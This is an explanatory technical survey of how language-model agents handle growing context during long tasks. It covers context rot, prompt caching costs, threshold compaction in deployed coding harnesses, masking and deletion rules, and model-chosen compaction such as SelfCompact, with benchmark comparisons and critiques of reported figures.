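# How language-model agents manage their own context, plans and configuration during long tasks

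## How a long task fills an agent's context

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. A tool call might run a command, open a file or search the web. A program called the harness runs each call and assembles the text the model receives at each step, which is the agent's context. The context has a maximum length, called the context window, measured in tokens of roughly three quarters of an English word each. Companies now use agents for jobs that take hundreds of tool calls, such as repairing software or researching a question across many web pages. Jobs this long require decisions about which parts of the record to keep in the context, whether the plan still works, and which tools and instructions the model needs. In most systems, fixed rules in the harness determine these things, but in a growing body of research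 the model makes some or all of the decisions.

### The ReAct loop

The basic design for an agent comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each step the model writes a thought, issues an action such as a search, and receives an observation (the tool's result). The thought only adds text to the context, where it can hold a plan or a progress note for later steps. The harness appends the thought, action and observation to everything that came before, then calls the model again.

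Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, write this loop as a formula. Let *q* be the task, *a<sub>i</sub>* the model's output at step *i* (thought and tool call together) and *o<sub>i</sub>* the result that comes back. The full record of outputs and results is the trajectory, τ = (*a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>T</sub>*, *o<sub>T</sub>*), and its probability is

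$$p(\tau \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} \pi_\theta\big(a_i \mid q,\, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}, o_{i-1}\big)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model with learned parameters θ. The product covers only the model's outputs, since the tools supply the rest. The model draws each action given the task and the entire history so far (the terms to the right of the bar), and nothing ever drops out of that history.

In 2022, agents' tasks used little context. The Wikipedia search tool that Yao and colleagues built returned the first five sentences of an article, and they capped their question-answering runs at seven steps because further steps did not help. Current tasks are much longer. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next on a set of software tasks.

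Suppose a coding agent with a 128,000-token window is looking for a bug in a large repository. Each tool call, with its result, adds an average of 2,000 tokens. After 60 calls the history holds 120,000 tokens, leaving room for four more calls. By then the model has processed far more than 120,000 tokens, because it rereads the history at every step: 2,000 tokens after the first call, 4,000 after the second, and so on.

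$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 60) = 3{,}660{,}000$$

The agent's peak tokens (the largest context it reached) were 120,000, and it processed about 3.7 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of calls would double the peak and roughly quadruple the total.

### Context rot

After the 64th call, the window is full, and the agent cannot take in another result unless something is removed from the context. A larger window delays this but has drawbacks.

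The other problem usually starts well before the window is full. As the history grows, models find it harder to find and use relevant information, and their performance falls. Researchers call this context rot. Both the length of the history and its contents contribute. In the bug hunt, the agent may read a file at call 5 and rewrite it at call 20, leaving both versions in the context. A wrong guess about the cause at call 10 stays there too, along with all the reasoning built on it. Li and colleagues argue that such leftovers bias later steps, and note that a model that solves a problem from a clean start often fails when given its own flawed reasoning. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in office software, where an agent splits expense claims into items on a form. Early tool results show values that later entries have replaced, and an agent that still has those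 results in context may fill in a field using the old values.

The best recent measurement comes from *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues at Meta, 2026), which used 420 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from GitHub issues (written reports of bugs or missing features) in 11 code repositories. The study compared agents that started each task in a fresh session with agents that worked through up to 40 issues from the same repository in a single session, keeping the earlier conversation. Both conditions used the same tasks and graders, so each task served as its own control, and each model attempted each task three times per condition. The researchers ran the long sessions with two context window sizes. With a 200,000-token window, the harness summarised older history whenever the window was nearly full, while a 1-million-token window kept almost the whole history in place, up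 to about 900,000 tokens.

| Model | Tasks solved, fresh sessions | Change in long sessions, 200,000-token window | Change in long sessions, 1-million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | −0.2 points | −4.3 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | −0.8 points | −7.1 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | −6.1 points | −15.1 points |

All three models did worse with the larger window, which suggests that information lost in summaries was not the main problem in long sessions. Two features of the experiment limit how far this result applies to a single long task. Most of the history came from other issues, so it was less relevant to the current task than an agent's own earlier steps would be. In long sessions, the models also wrote 20 to 60% fewer tokens per task and inspected fewer files, even with the smaller window. Some of the drop in performance may come from reduced effort and skipped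 checks, and Froger and colleagues do not separate these causes.

A similar drop in effort appears within single tasks. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open-weight models on web research questions. Long before the context window was full, the models often gave up or submitted a wrong answer that they had marked as uncertain in their last reasoning. For the model GLM-4.7, 58.2% of runs on one benchmark ended in one of these two ways. When the researchers prompted the model to keep searching, up to twice per run, the share fell only to 57.8%. Telling an agent to persist apparently does little while the record of its failed attempts stays in the context.

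Some reported declines are much steeper. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, kept the task fixed and enlarged the environment the agent had to read, for instance by adding courses and emails to a search for exam dates. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96.0% with 8,000 tokens of material to 14.7% with 256,000. Context rot doesn't explain the whole drop, because more material also meant more work, and the largest setting exceeded the model's 200,000-token window, so the harness cut off the oldest text.

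Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, concludes that the number of dependent steps, rather than the length of the context, drives the decline in agents' performance. The study tested nine models on synthetic chains of operations, such as keeping account balances, and held the number of operations constant while varying the text around them. Shortening the history made success fall faster as chains grew longer. However, the models were small or old by current standards, and a single mistake in such a chain spoils everything after it, so the result may reflect the harm done by careless cutting more than the effect of long contexts in general.

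*EdgeBench* (2026) found that a larger context window helped. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a 1-million-token window than with a 200,000-token window after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. This need not contradict the Meta result, because the extra room in EdgeBench held more of the agent's work on the current task, whereas much of the extra history at Meta came from issues already closed. Together, the two experiments suggest, but do not test, that what fills the context matters more than its length.

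### The prompt cache

Rereading 3.7 million tokens to use a 120,000-token history would be very expensive without prompt caching. *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, explains how it works. The model retains nothing between requests, so the harness resends the full context at every step. Most of each request is identical to the previous one, so the provider stores its computation for text it has already processed. When a new request begins with the same text, the provider reuses that computation and charges less. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the standard rate, and *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41 to 80% on long agent tasks across three providers.

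Caching would cut the input cost of the bug hunt from about $29 to about $1.91. For the model Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $8 per million tokens of ordinary input, $10 per million to store text in the cache for five minutes, and $0.20 per million to read it back. Without a cache, all 3.66 million input tokens are charged at the ordinary rate. With one, the agent writes each of its 120,000 tokens once ($1.20) and reads back 3.54 million ($0.71). The model's output costs extra in both cases.

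These savings depend on an exact match from the first token onward. The stored computation for each token depends on all the tokens before it, so changing a word near the beginning invalidates the stored computation for everything after it, even where the text is the same. If, after call 60, the harness deletes one line from the first tool result, the next request has to reprocess nearly 120,000 tokens, which costs about $1.20 instead of the roughly 4 cents an ordinary step would cost at that point.

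Appending text is therefore cheap, but the cost of editing old text rises in proportion to how much text follows the edit. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) describes a harness that kept only the latest 12 rounds of tool results and cost 1.85 times as much as one that kept everything. To limit such costs, harness designers put the most stable text first. Claude Code opens each request with its core instructions and tool definitions, continues with notes on the project, and ends with the conversation. Because the tool definitions are at the front, an agent that changes its own tools partway through a task can invalidate the entire cache.

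### Four answers

The simplest way to handle a growing history is to keep all of it, as the plain ReAct loop does, and rely on a large context window and a warm cache.

Most deployed harnesses compress the agent's history by rule. When a set condition is met, typically a token threshold, the harness performs a compaction, which replaces part of the history with a shorter summary. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) calls this harness-driven management. The working model usually writes the summary, but the harness determines when compaction happens and which part of the history the summary covers.

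Another model can also manage an agent's context. In this approach, called orchestration, a planner or manager directs one or more working agents and gives each only the information it needs. Sun and colleagues object that these systems typically rely on handcrafted workflows, which suit one kind of problem and are hard to train as a whole.

Finally, the harness can give the working model actions that change its own context. The model can summarise its history when it chooses, or replace a particular run of steps. It can also open a branch, a temporary separate context for one sub-task that returns only the result. Devoto and colleagues call this model-driven management. Some systems extend it to the agent's whole configuration, meaning its sub-goal, strategy instructions, tools, knowledge and context rules.

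All four answers involve several decisions that are easily confused. In the bug hunt, one is when to act, which could be at call 30, just after the agent has ruled out the file parser, or at call 55, when the window is nearly full. Another is what to remove, since the reasoning about the parser may be worthless while an error message found along the way is still useful. A third is how to remove it. The harness can delete the text, summarise it, or move it to a file from which the agent can fetch it later. A fourth is whether to change the agent's plan and tools, which may no longer suit the problem once the parser has been ruled out. A system can let the model make one of these decisions and leave the others to rules, so calling a system "model-driven" doesn't make clear which decisions the model makes.

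### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks supply most of the measurements that bear on these choices.

- **BrowseComp** has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web but have short answers that are easy to check.
- **BrowseComp-Plus**, by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, takes 830 of those questions and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that different agents search the same material.
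- **DeepSearchQA**, by Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, sets 900 research prompts in 17 fields, most demandingly those that ask for a complete list of answers, where the agent must judge for itself when to stop looking.
- **GAIA** tests reasoning, web browsing and general tool use, as *BrowseMaster* (2025) summarises it.
- **SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 real software issues, and unit tests decide whether the agent's change to the code resolves each one.

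Documents in the BrowseComp-Plus collection average 5,179 words, so fewer than twenty would fill a 128,000-token window if an agent read them in full. SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its value as a measure of the strongest models' abilities, but it is still useful for comparing two ways of managing context on the same model, because the model's prior knowledge of the issues is the same under both.

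## Rules that compress the history from outside the model

Most commonly, the harness compacts the history when it reaches a token threshold, whatever the working model is doing at that moment. Other rules delete old text without summarising it, which costs less and has often worked just as well.

### Threshold compaction

Suppose the harness in the bug hunt has a threshold of 120,000 tokens. It proceeds as follows:

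1. After each model response, the harness counts the tokens in the context.
2. Below the threshold, the ReAct loop carries on as usual. After call 60 the count reaches 120,000, and the harness pauses the task.
3. The harness sends the history to a model, usually the working model itself, with an instruction to summarise it.
4. It replaces the history with the summary, which might be 5,000 tokens long, and keeps the original task.
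5. The agent makes call 61 from this shorter context, which then starts growing again.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSum*, express steps 3 and 4 as a formula. If *q* is the task, *H<sub>t</sub>* the history after step *t*, and π<sub>sum</sub> the model that writes the summary *s*, then

$$s \sim \pi_{\text{sum}}(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad H_t \leftarrow (q, s)$$

After the replacement, the agent's only information about its earlier work is what *s* contains and what it can look up again. Each new summary also summarizes the previous one, so a detail from call 5 must be kept in every compaction to be useful at call 200.

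ReSum is a common research baseline. Wu and colleagues tested it on web agents with a 32,000-token window and trained a separate model to write the summaries, using over 9,000 pairs of conversations and summaries. Without training of the agents themselves, ReSum beat ReAct by an average of 4.5% on three search benchmarks when both were limited to 60 tool calls. Wu and colleagues considered letting the agent choose when to summarise, as Li and colleagues' self-compacting agents later did, but judged that most agents of the time could not do this reliably.

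The instruction in step 3 largely determines what the summary keeps. The default prompt in Anthropic's *Context editing* documentation requests the task, the current state of the work, discoveries (including failed approaches), next steps, and the user's preferences. *ACON* (2025) improves such an instruction automatically. It runs a fixed agent on the same tasks with and without compression. A language model compares the two contexts and explains what went wrong, then a model rewrites the instruction using that feedback.

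A summary can also mislead the agent by mentioning requests the agent has already handled. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reproduces the warning that the coding agent Hermes puts before each summary to prevent this. The warning tells the model to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions" and to respond only to the latest user message.

### What deployed agents do

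*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven agent harnesses, almost all for coding, and found that seven use threshold compaction.

| Agent | When it compacts | What happens to the history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13,000 tokens before the usable window is full | A summary replaces it, and up to five files return to the context |
| Codex CLI | At a configurable token limit | A summary replaces it, written locally or through a dedicated OpenAI service |
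| Gemini CLI | At half the model's token limit | The latest 30% stays word for word |
| Mistral Vibe | At a set token count, or when a turn overflows the window | Earlier user messages return alongside the summary |
| Hermes | At about half the window, and at least 64,000 tokens | The first three messages and recent turns stay, and a database keeps the full transcript |
| Pi | About 16,000 tokens before the window is full | The latest 20,000 tokens stay, and the new summary builds on the old one |
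| OpenCode | Shortly before the input limit | The last two user turns stay, and the new summary builds on the old one |

Among the other systems, Mini-SWE-agent keeps its full history, and Aider summarises the older half of its chat history whenever that history exceeds a limit (1,024 tokens by default).

The thresholds in the table differ widely. On a 1-million-token window, Gemini CLI would compact at 500,000 tokens, or 50% of the window, whereas Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) put Claude Code's trigger at 97% in *Beyond Token Savings*. An agent that compacts that late spends much more of its time in the range where Froger and colleagues saw performance fall.

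Satish and colleagues cite a trace of 13 million sessions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which sessions with at least one compaction consumed 44.2% of all tokens. The median compaction removed 72.8% of the context.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two kinds of compaction for developers who build their own agents on Claude. In on-demand compaction, which Anthropic recommends, the application requests a summary when the developer's code calls for one, then swaps it in. In the other kind, the API compacts once the input reaches a token count that the developer has set. Claude writes the summary in both cases but does not choose when to compact. On-demand compaction can also run in the background while the agent keeps working, which avoids the pause in step 2.

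### Deleting text without a summary

Tool results are the obvious thing to delete. They made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of the coding agent SWE-agent (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025, *The Complexity Trap*), and many are easy to get back. An agent that needs an old file again can reread it, so the harness can replace the file's text with a short placeholder and keep the record of the call (He, 2026, *Context engineering*).

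Lindenbauer and colleagues use the term observation masking for a rule that replaces older results with placeholders. At step *t*, with a window of *M* turns, the harness replaces the result of step *i* if *i* < *t* − *M* and shows newer results in full.

The model's own reasoning and tool calls remain, so the context still grows, but more slowly. By default, Anthropic's version clears all but the latest three tool results once the context passes 100,000 tokens. Developers can exempt particular tools. If the agent has a memory tool for saving notes to files, it receives a warning shortly before the clearing so it can save what it needs.

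Harsher rules delete the reasoning too. Truncation keeps only the last *N* turns. Discard-all removes the whole record of tool calls and restarts the agent with only the original task.

A harness can also make more severe cuts as the context fills up. *ContextPipe* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how full the context will be after the model's next response. Below 60%, the harness changes nothing. From 60% it removes descriptions of tools that the agent is unlikely to need, from 75% it clears old tool results, and from 90% it drops the oldest rounds entirely. On one repository's tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, this used 31% fewer tokens than keeping everything but shortened response time by only 9%, and less of the input came from the cache.

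*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a method that deletes text according to its role in the work. The model uses a tool to mark where each episode of work begins and ends, and labels it as exploration (such as reading files) or action (such as editing them). For each action, it lists the explorations that the action relied on. When the context exceeds 80,000 tokens, a fixed algorithm starts removing text. It begins with the oldest finished action, because the edits are saved on disk. It can remove an exploration only after removing every action that relied on it. Within an episode, it removes bulky search results first, then file contents and command output, and finally the whole episode. It never removes the user's messages.

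Semenov and Dorofeev had GPT-5.4 work through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems, in one session of 80 million tokens. It solved 68.25%, against 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. The tasks were unrelated, so forgetting earlier ones did little harm. Froger and colleagues found a drop of only 0.2 points for the same model in long sessions with ordinary summaries, so Semenov and Dorofeev's result doesn't show that eviction by structure is better than ordinary summaries.

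The direct comparison with compaction covered only one run of each method on three code repositories. Eviction by structure cost 23% less. On the Linux kernel, compaction after the first task lost details that the second task needed, so the agent had to explore the code again. The agent using eviction by structure kept those details but later got stuck in a loop while setting up an emulator and needed human help.

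### What a compaction costs

Compaction makes later calls cheaper, but producing the summary costs money. The break-even calculation for the bug hunt uses the price of one fresh input token as its unit, with assumed prices of 0.1 units per cached input token and 5 units per output token.

Without compaction, every call after the 60th rereads 120,000 cached tokens, at a cost of 12,000 units. New tool results cost the same in both cases, so the comparison can ignore them. With a 5,000-token summary, the costs are:

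- 12,000 units to read the history from the cache once more, in order to summarise it
- 25,000 units to write the summary
- 5,000 units to read the summary on the next call, when it is not yet in the cache
- 500 units to reread it on each call after that

After *n* further calls, the agent that kept its history has spent 12,000*n* units, and the agent that compacted has spent 42,000 + 500(*n* − 1). The two are equal at *n* ≈ 3.6, so the compaction pays for itself by the fourth call. A 1,000-token summary costs 18,000 units up to and including the next call, then 100 per call, and pays for itself by the second. For a history of *H* tokens and a summary of *S* tokens, the break-even point under these prices is

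$$n = \frac{H + 59S}{H - S}$$

By a simpler rule, compaction saves money when the history is more than ten times as long as the summary. The rule compares one reading of the history from the cache (*H*/10) with one fresh reading of the summary (*S*). In the bug hunt, the history is 24 times as long as the summary, so by this rule compaction would save money on the next call. The rule leaves out the cost of producing the summary, 37,000 units, which comes mostly from the high price of output.

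The break-even point comes much later if the summarising request cannot use the cache, which happens when the harness sends the history to a different model or puts new instructions in front of it. Reading the history then costs 120,000 units, and the 5,000-token summary takes 13 calls to pay for itself. Cheaper caching also delays the break-even point. Satish and colleagues note that cached input for Claude Fable 5.1 costs a fortieth of the ordinary price. At that rate, keeping a long history costs so little that the same summary would take 12 calls to break even.

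Deletion avoids the cost of writing but still invalidates part of the cache. If the harness clears 100,000 tokens of old results at once, the next call has to process the remaining 20,000 tokens afresh, and the saving exceeds the cost by the second call. A rolling window is more expensive because it changes the text at every step. With a window of ten results, each call in the bug hunt would reprocess about 20,000 tokens at full price, which is more than the 12,000 units it costs to reread the whole history from the cache. To address this problem, Anthropic's API lets developers set a minimum number of tokens to clear, and it leaves the context unchanged if it can't clear that many.

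### Comparisons on coding tasks

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking against summarising on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using five model setups. Masking hid tool results more than ten turns old. The summariser condensed 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten intact.

| Model | Everything kept | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
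| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

*Share of tasks solved and average cost per task.*

Each solve rate has a margin of error of roughly three to four points, so most differences within a row could be due to chance. In the last row, however, both methods solved significantly fewer tasks than the agent that kept everything. Masking was the cheapest option in four of the five setups.

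Agents worked for longer with summaries, which offset some of the savings. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. The summarising calls also added up to 7.2% of the total cost.

An agent that masked from the start and summarized only after a longer stretch of turns cost 7% less than one that used masking alone and 11% less than one that used summaries alone. It also solved 2.6 percentage points more of the tasks than the agent that kept everything, but with only 50 tasks, that is about one extra task.

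The study by Satish and colleagues is newer and much larger, with nearly 35,000 runs. It covered 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 40 from an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, and repeated each combination of task, model and rule three times. It varied the method of compression, the trigger, and the share of the context removed. These are some of the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Rule | Qwen3.5-35B | Devstral Small 2 | GLM-4.7-Flash | Input cost for Qwen |
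|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 53.0% | 55.7% | 41.0% | 1.00 |
| Drop the oldest messages | 44.3% | 55.7% | 38.3% | 0.87 |
| Clear old tool results at a threshold | 53.7% | 53.0% | 38.7% | 0.71 |
| Clear an old tool result at every step | 51.3% | 38.7% | 41.3% | 0.95 |
| Summarise everything | 42.0% | 52.7% | 28.3% | 0.93 |
| Clear tool results, then summarise | 52.0% | 54.3% | 36.3% | 0.82 |

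For Qwen, clearing at a threshold solved as many tasks as keeping everything, at 71% of the input cost. Clearing at every step saved only 5%, as the cache calculation would suggest. With the same rule, Devstral's solve rate fell by 17 points. Summarising the whole history was the worst choice for two of the three models. But when Satish and colleagues used a summary with fixed headings and kept recent messages word for word, all three models' solve rates were 7 to 9 points higher than with a structured summary of everything.

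Compression did more harm on Terminal-Bench. Of the 12 rules tested with Qwen, 11 lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points, and the agent took longer under every one of them. Satish and colleagues suspect that an agent repairing code can recover lost information from the files, while many command-line tasks depend on output that appeared only once.

The study's main weakness is its very low compression thresholds. The harness started compressing at 10,000 to 24,000 tokens on SWE-bench and 2,000 to 7,000 on Terminal-Bench, far below the thresholds of deployed agents. These runs show the damage that early compression does to fairly short histories, where context rot is mild and compression can help little. On a subset of 25 tasks, Qwen's success rate with full summaries rose from 50.7% to 62.7% when the threshold was raised from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens.

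### Comparisons on search tasks

Discarding everything has worked well in web research. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) applied several rules whenever the context passed 80% of a 128,000-token window. On BrowseComp, the model scored 51.4 without any of them, 60.2 with summaries and 67.6 with discard-all.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) found the same order on 200 BrowseComp questions, and the rules that allowed more steps scored higher. It offers the explanation that each reset gives the model a fresh attempt at the question, and only one attempt has to succeed. *GLM-5* (2026) combined two rules, keeping only recent results and discarding everything if the context still passed 32,000 tokens. The combination scored 75.9 on BrowseComp, higher than discard-all alone.

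Xia and colleagues compared the rules on the same models and found much smaller differences between them. These are average scores across BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and a third search benchmark:

| Rule | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summarise at a token threshold | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Discard all tool results but the last | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Keep the latest three turns' results | 60.1% | 59.9% |
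| Keep the latest three, and summarise at a threshold | 62.9% | 60.2% |

All of these rules helped considerably, and which one was used mattered less. Discarding had no clear advantage here, possibly because Xia and colleagues capped each run at 100 turns, whereas the runs with summaries in the DeepSeek test averaged 364 steps.

Their data also support the idea that the rules work by keeping the agent searching. With summaries, the share of Qwen's BrowseComp runs that ended in giving up or in an uncertain wrong answer fell from 53.4% to 2.4%. The average number of tool calls rose from 22 to 58, and 38% of runs now ended without an answer. Some of the improvement therefore comes from extra work, which an agent can also do in other ways. On the third benchmark, Xia and colleagues ran the plain ReAct agent several times, discarded the runs that ended in doubt, and took a majority vote among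 the rest. For the same number of tool calls, this matched or beat the best context rule.

Fresh attempts help less on questions that need a long chain of findings, such as those in the *LoHoSearch* (2026) benchmark. Discard-all, together with a check of the answer before submission, raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 14.03 points on BrowseComp but by only 6.8 points, to 16.82%, on LoHoSearch.

### The case for simple rules

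A developer who clears old tool results at a threshold knows in advance exactly what the model will see. Clearing needs no extra model call and can't introduce a false statement into the context, as a faulty summary can. It also doesn't depend on the quality of a summariser. When Satish and colleagues had a smaller model write the summaries, the success rate with full summaries fell from 53.3% to as low as 28.0%. On coding tasks, clearing has mostly matched or beaten summaries, but the losses vary so much between models that a developer would have to test any method before relying on it.

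Simple rules still need tuning. Lindenbauer and colleagues' ten-turn window worked badly in a second harness, OpenHands, until they widened it to 58 turns. This was apparently because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, while SWE-agent removes them.

A fixed rule also applies regardless of how useful the current text is. *AgentSwing* (2026) describes a search for a rapper's identity in which the context reached its limit at turn 23. By then it held several wrong guesses and one new, correct clue. Discard-all sent the agent back to a broad search, and a summary preserved the leading wrong guess. Keeping the last few turns saved the clue, and the agent found the answer. In another of the paper's examples, discard-all was the better choice.

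## Letting the model decide when to summarise

In the bug hunt, a summary written at call 30, just after the agent has ruled out the file parser, loses very little because 60,000 tokens of reading can be reduced to one finding. If the harness's threshold triggers the summary at call 60, the agent may be halfway through changing three files, with an untested idea about the cause. The summary then has to include the unfinished edits, the idea and the reasons for it.

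According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), this is hard because the agent commits to a summary before it knows which question it will need the summary to answer.

The model doing the task has information that a token counter lacks, such as whether it is in the middle of a complex rewrite, which is a bad time to summarise. *Autonomous context compression*, an announcement from the agent software company LangChain, lists some good times: after the agent finishes a piece of work, after it draws a conclusion from a lot of reading, before it starts a long series of edits, and when new requirements make the old ones irrelevant.

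In March 2026, LangChain gave its Deep Agents harness a tool that lets the model start a compaction itself. The tool keeps the most recent messages, up to 10% of the available context, and summarises everything earlier. The harness still compacts automatically at 85% of the model's context limit. LangChain tuned the tool to be conservative because a badly timed compaction disrupts the work, even though the full history remains in files. No agent used the tool in LangChain's tests on Terminal-Bench 2. LangChain reports that agents that compacted elsewhere mostly chose good moments, but gives no figures.

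### How SelfCompact works

Li and colleagues took a different approach in June 2026 with a design called SelfCompact. Instead of waiting for the model to use a tool, the harness regularly asks it whether this is a good moment to compact. The method needs no training:

1. The agent works through the ReAct loop as usual. Every *N* steps, the harness adds a list of questions, called a rubric, to the end of the context.
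2. The working model answers the questions, and its answers lead to a verdict of "compress" or "continue".
3. If the verdict is "continue", the harness removes the questions and answers, and the agent carries on as if nothing had happened.
4. If the verdict is "compress", the harness adds an instruction to summarise, and the same model writes the summary.
5. The harness discards the history and restarts the agent with only the original task and the summary.

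If *C* is the context, *P<sub>R</sub>* the rubric and *P<sub>S</sub>* the instruction to summarise, then at every *N*th step

$$r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid C, P_R), \qquad C \leftarrow \begin{cases} (q, s), \;\; s \sim \pi(\cdot \mid C, P_R, r, P_S) & \text{if } r = \text{compress} \\ C & \text{if } r = \text{continue} \end{cases}$$

The rubric for search tasks has four questions. Has the agent just completed a step, rather than stopping mid-thought? Can it reduce what matters to three to five facts? Has it learned anything since the last compaction? Is it stuck, with at least three of its last four searches returning nothing new? The model must support each "yes" with a quotation from the history, and an answer without evidence counts as "no". The verdict is "compress" only if the first three answers are "yes" and the last is "no". A summary might drop the list of failed searches, which helps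 a stuck agent avoid repeating them.

In mathematics, the rubric covers whether the model has stated a final answer, whether its last two rounds added anything new, and whether it can name its exact next step. The model compresses its context if it has an answer, or if it is stuck but knows what to try next. Being stuck can therefore be a reason to compress, unlike in search, where it counts against compressing.

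The harness still makes many of the decisions. It determines when to ask the model whether to summarise, and a compaction always covers the whole history. On search tasks, a "compress" verdict takes effect only from the third round, above 40,000 tokens, and if there has been no earlier summary, so the model can choose to summarise at most once per task. The harness also forces a compaction whenever the context passes 30% of the window, regardless of the rubric's verdict.

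Li and colleagues describe the overhead of asking the model whether to summarise as negligible because the reply is only about 60 tokens long, but the model also has to reread the history from the cache each time. In the bug hunt, asking after every tenth call would increase the amount of history reread over the first 60 calls by about 12%, and asking after every second call would increase it by about 53%. Asking more often does catch more of the good moments to summarise.

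### SelfCompact on search tasks

Li and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 150 questions from each of BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and DeepSearchQA. The competing rules all took effect when the context reached 30% of the window.

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 36.6%, $0.13 | 54.6%, $0.19 | 48.9%, $0.25 |
| Summarise at the threshold | 41.5%, $0.05 | 59.3%, $0.06 | 54.7%, $0.14 |
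| Discard everything at the threshold | 38.2%, $0.03 | 57.5%, $0.04 | 52.1%, $0.09 |
| Keep only the last three turns | 41.2%, $0.04 | 59.6%, $0.06 | 55.4%, $0.10 |
| SelfCompact | 46.4%, $0.07 | 63.9%, $0.08 | 59.2%, $0.13 |

*Average accuracy across the three benchmarks, and cost per question.*

SelfCompact had the highest average accuracy with every model, 4.5 to 4.9 points above summarising at the threshold. Its only loss in the nine individual comparisons was with MiMo-V2-Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, where it scored 62.9% and keeping the last three turns scored 63.5%. SelfCompact beat summarising at the threshold by 5 to 20 points on the hardest two-fifths of questions, those where the agent wrote the most without compaction, but there was no clear difference on easy questions.

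SelfCompact's reported saving of 30 to 70% is relative to an agent that never compacts its context, and simple rules save at least as much in most cases. SelfCompact cost about 40% more than threshold summaries with GLM-4.7-Flash and a third more with MiniMax-M2.5, but slightly less with MiMo-V2-Flash. Even where it costs more, five points of accuracy may well be worth an extra two cents per question.

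The paper's token counts need some caution. It lists an average of 13.6 million tokens for the uncompacted GLM-4.7-Flash agent on BrowseComp, but with a 128,000-token window and at most 100 model calls per question, the model could read at most 12.8 million.

When Li and colleagues removed the rubric from SelfCompact and let the model summarise at any point, GLM-4.7-Flash's average accuracy fell from 46.4% to 41.0%, about the same as its accuracy with threshold summaries. They conclude that open-weight models can reliably recognise when to compact only if they have concrete conditions to check. They report this comparison for only one of the three search models.

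The settings for GLM-4.7-Flash are also a problem. Compaction is forced at 30% of the window, or 38,400 tokens, but the rubric's verdict only counts from 40,000. The forced compaction should therefore almost always have come first, and the limit of one summary would then have prevented the rubric from triggering another. With these settings, SelfCompact would have behaved almost exactly like threshold summaries, yet it scored 4.9 points higher.

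The paper's examples don't fit the settings either. One BrowseComp-Plus question asks for a band formed by a musician who had attended art college, worked in a boutique and played in a group that sold over 100 million records. With threshold summaries, MiniMax-M2.5 compacted four times, and each summary repeated the names the model had already ruled out. It kept returning to those names and guessed Wings, Paul McCartney's band. With SelfCompact, the model compacted once, at turn 41, and its summary kept the clues but not the names. It then tried David Coverdale and found the right answer, his band Whitesnake.

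By then the SelfCompact agent's context had grown to 118,600 tokens, although the harness should have forced a compaction at about 59,000. In all three of the paper's worked examples, the model compacts later than the 30% mark, while the main text says it usually compacts earlier. Either the runs used different settings from those listed, or something besides the rubric's timing contributed to the improvement. Each example is also a single run of a model whose output varies randomly, so the examples show how timing could help but don't prove that it did.

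### SelfCompact in mathematics

The largest improvement in the paper is 18.1 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on problems from a February 2026 competition. Without compaction, the model had a budget of 16,000 tokens per problem, while with SelfCompact it used an average of 93,000, so much of the improvement could come from using more tokens.

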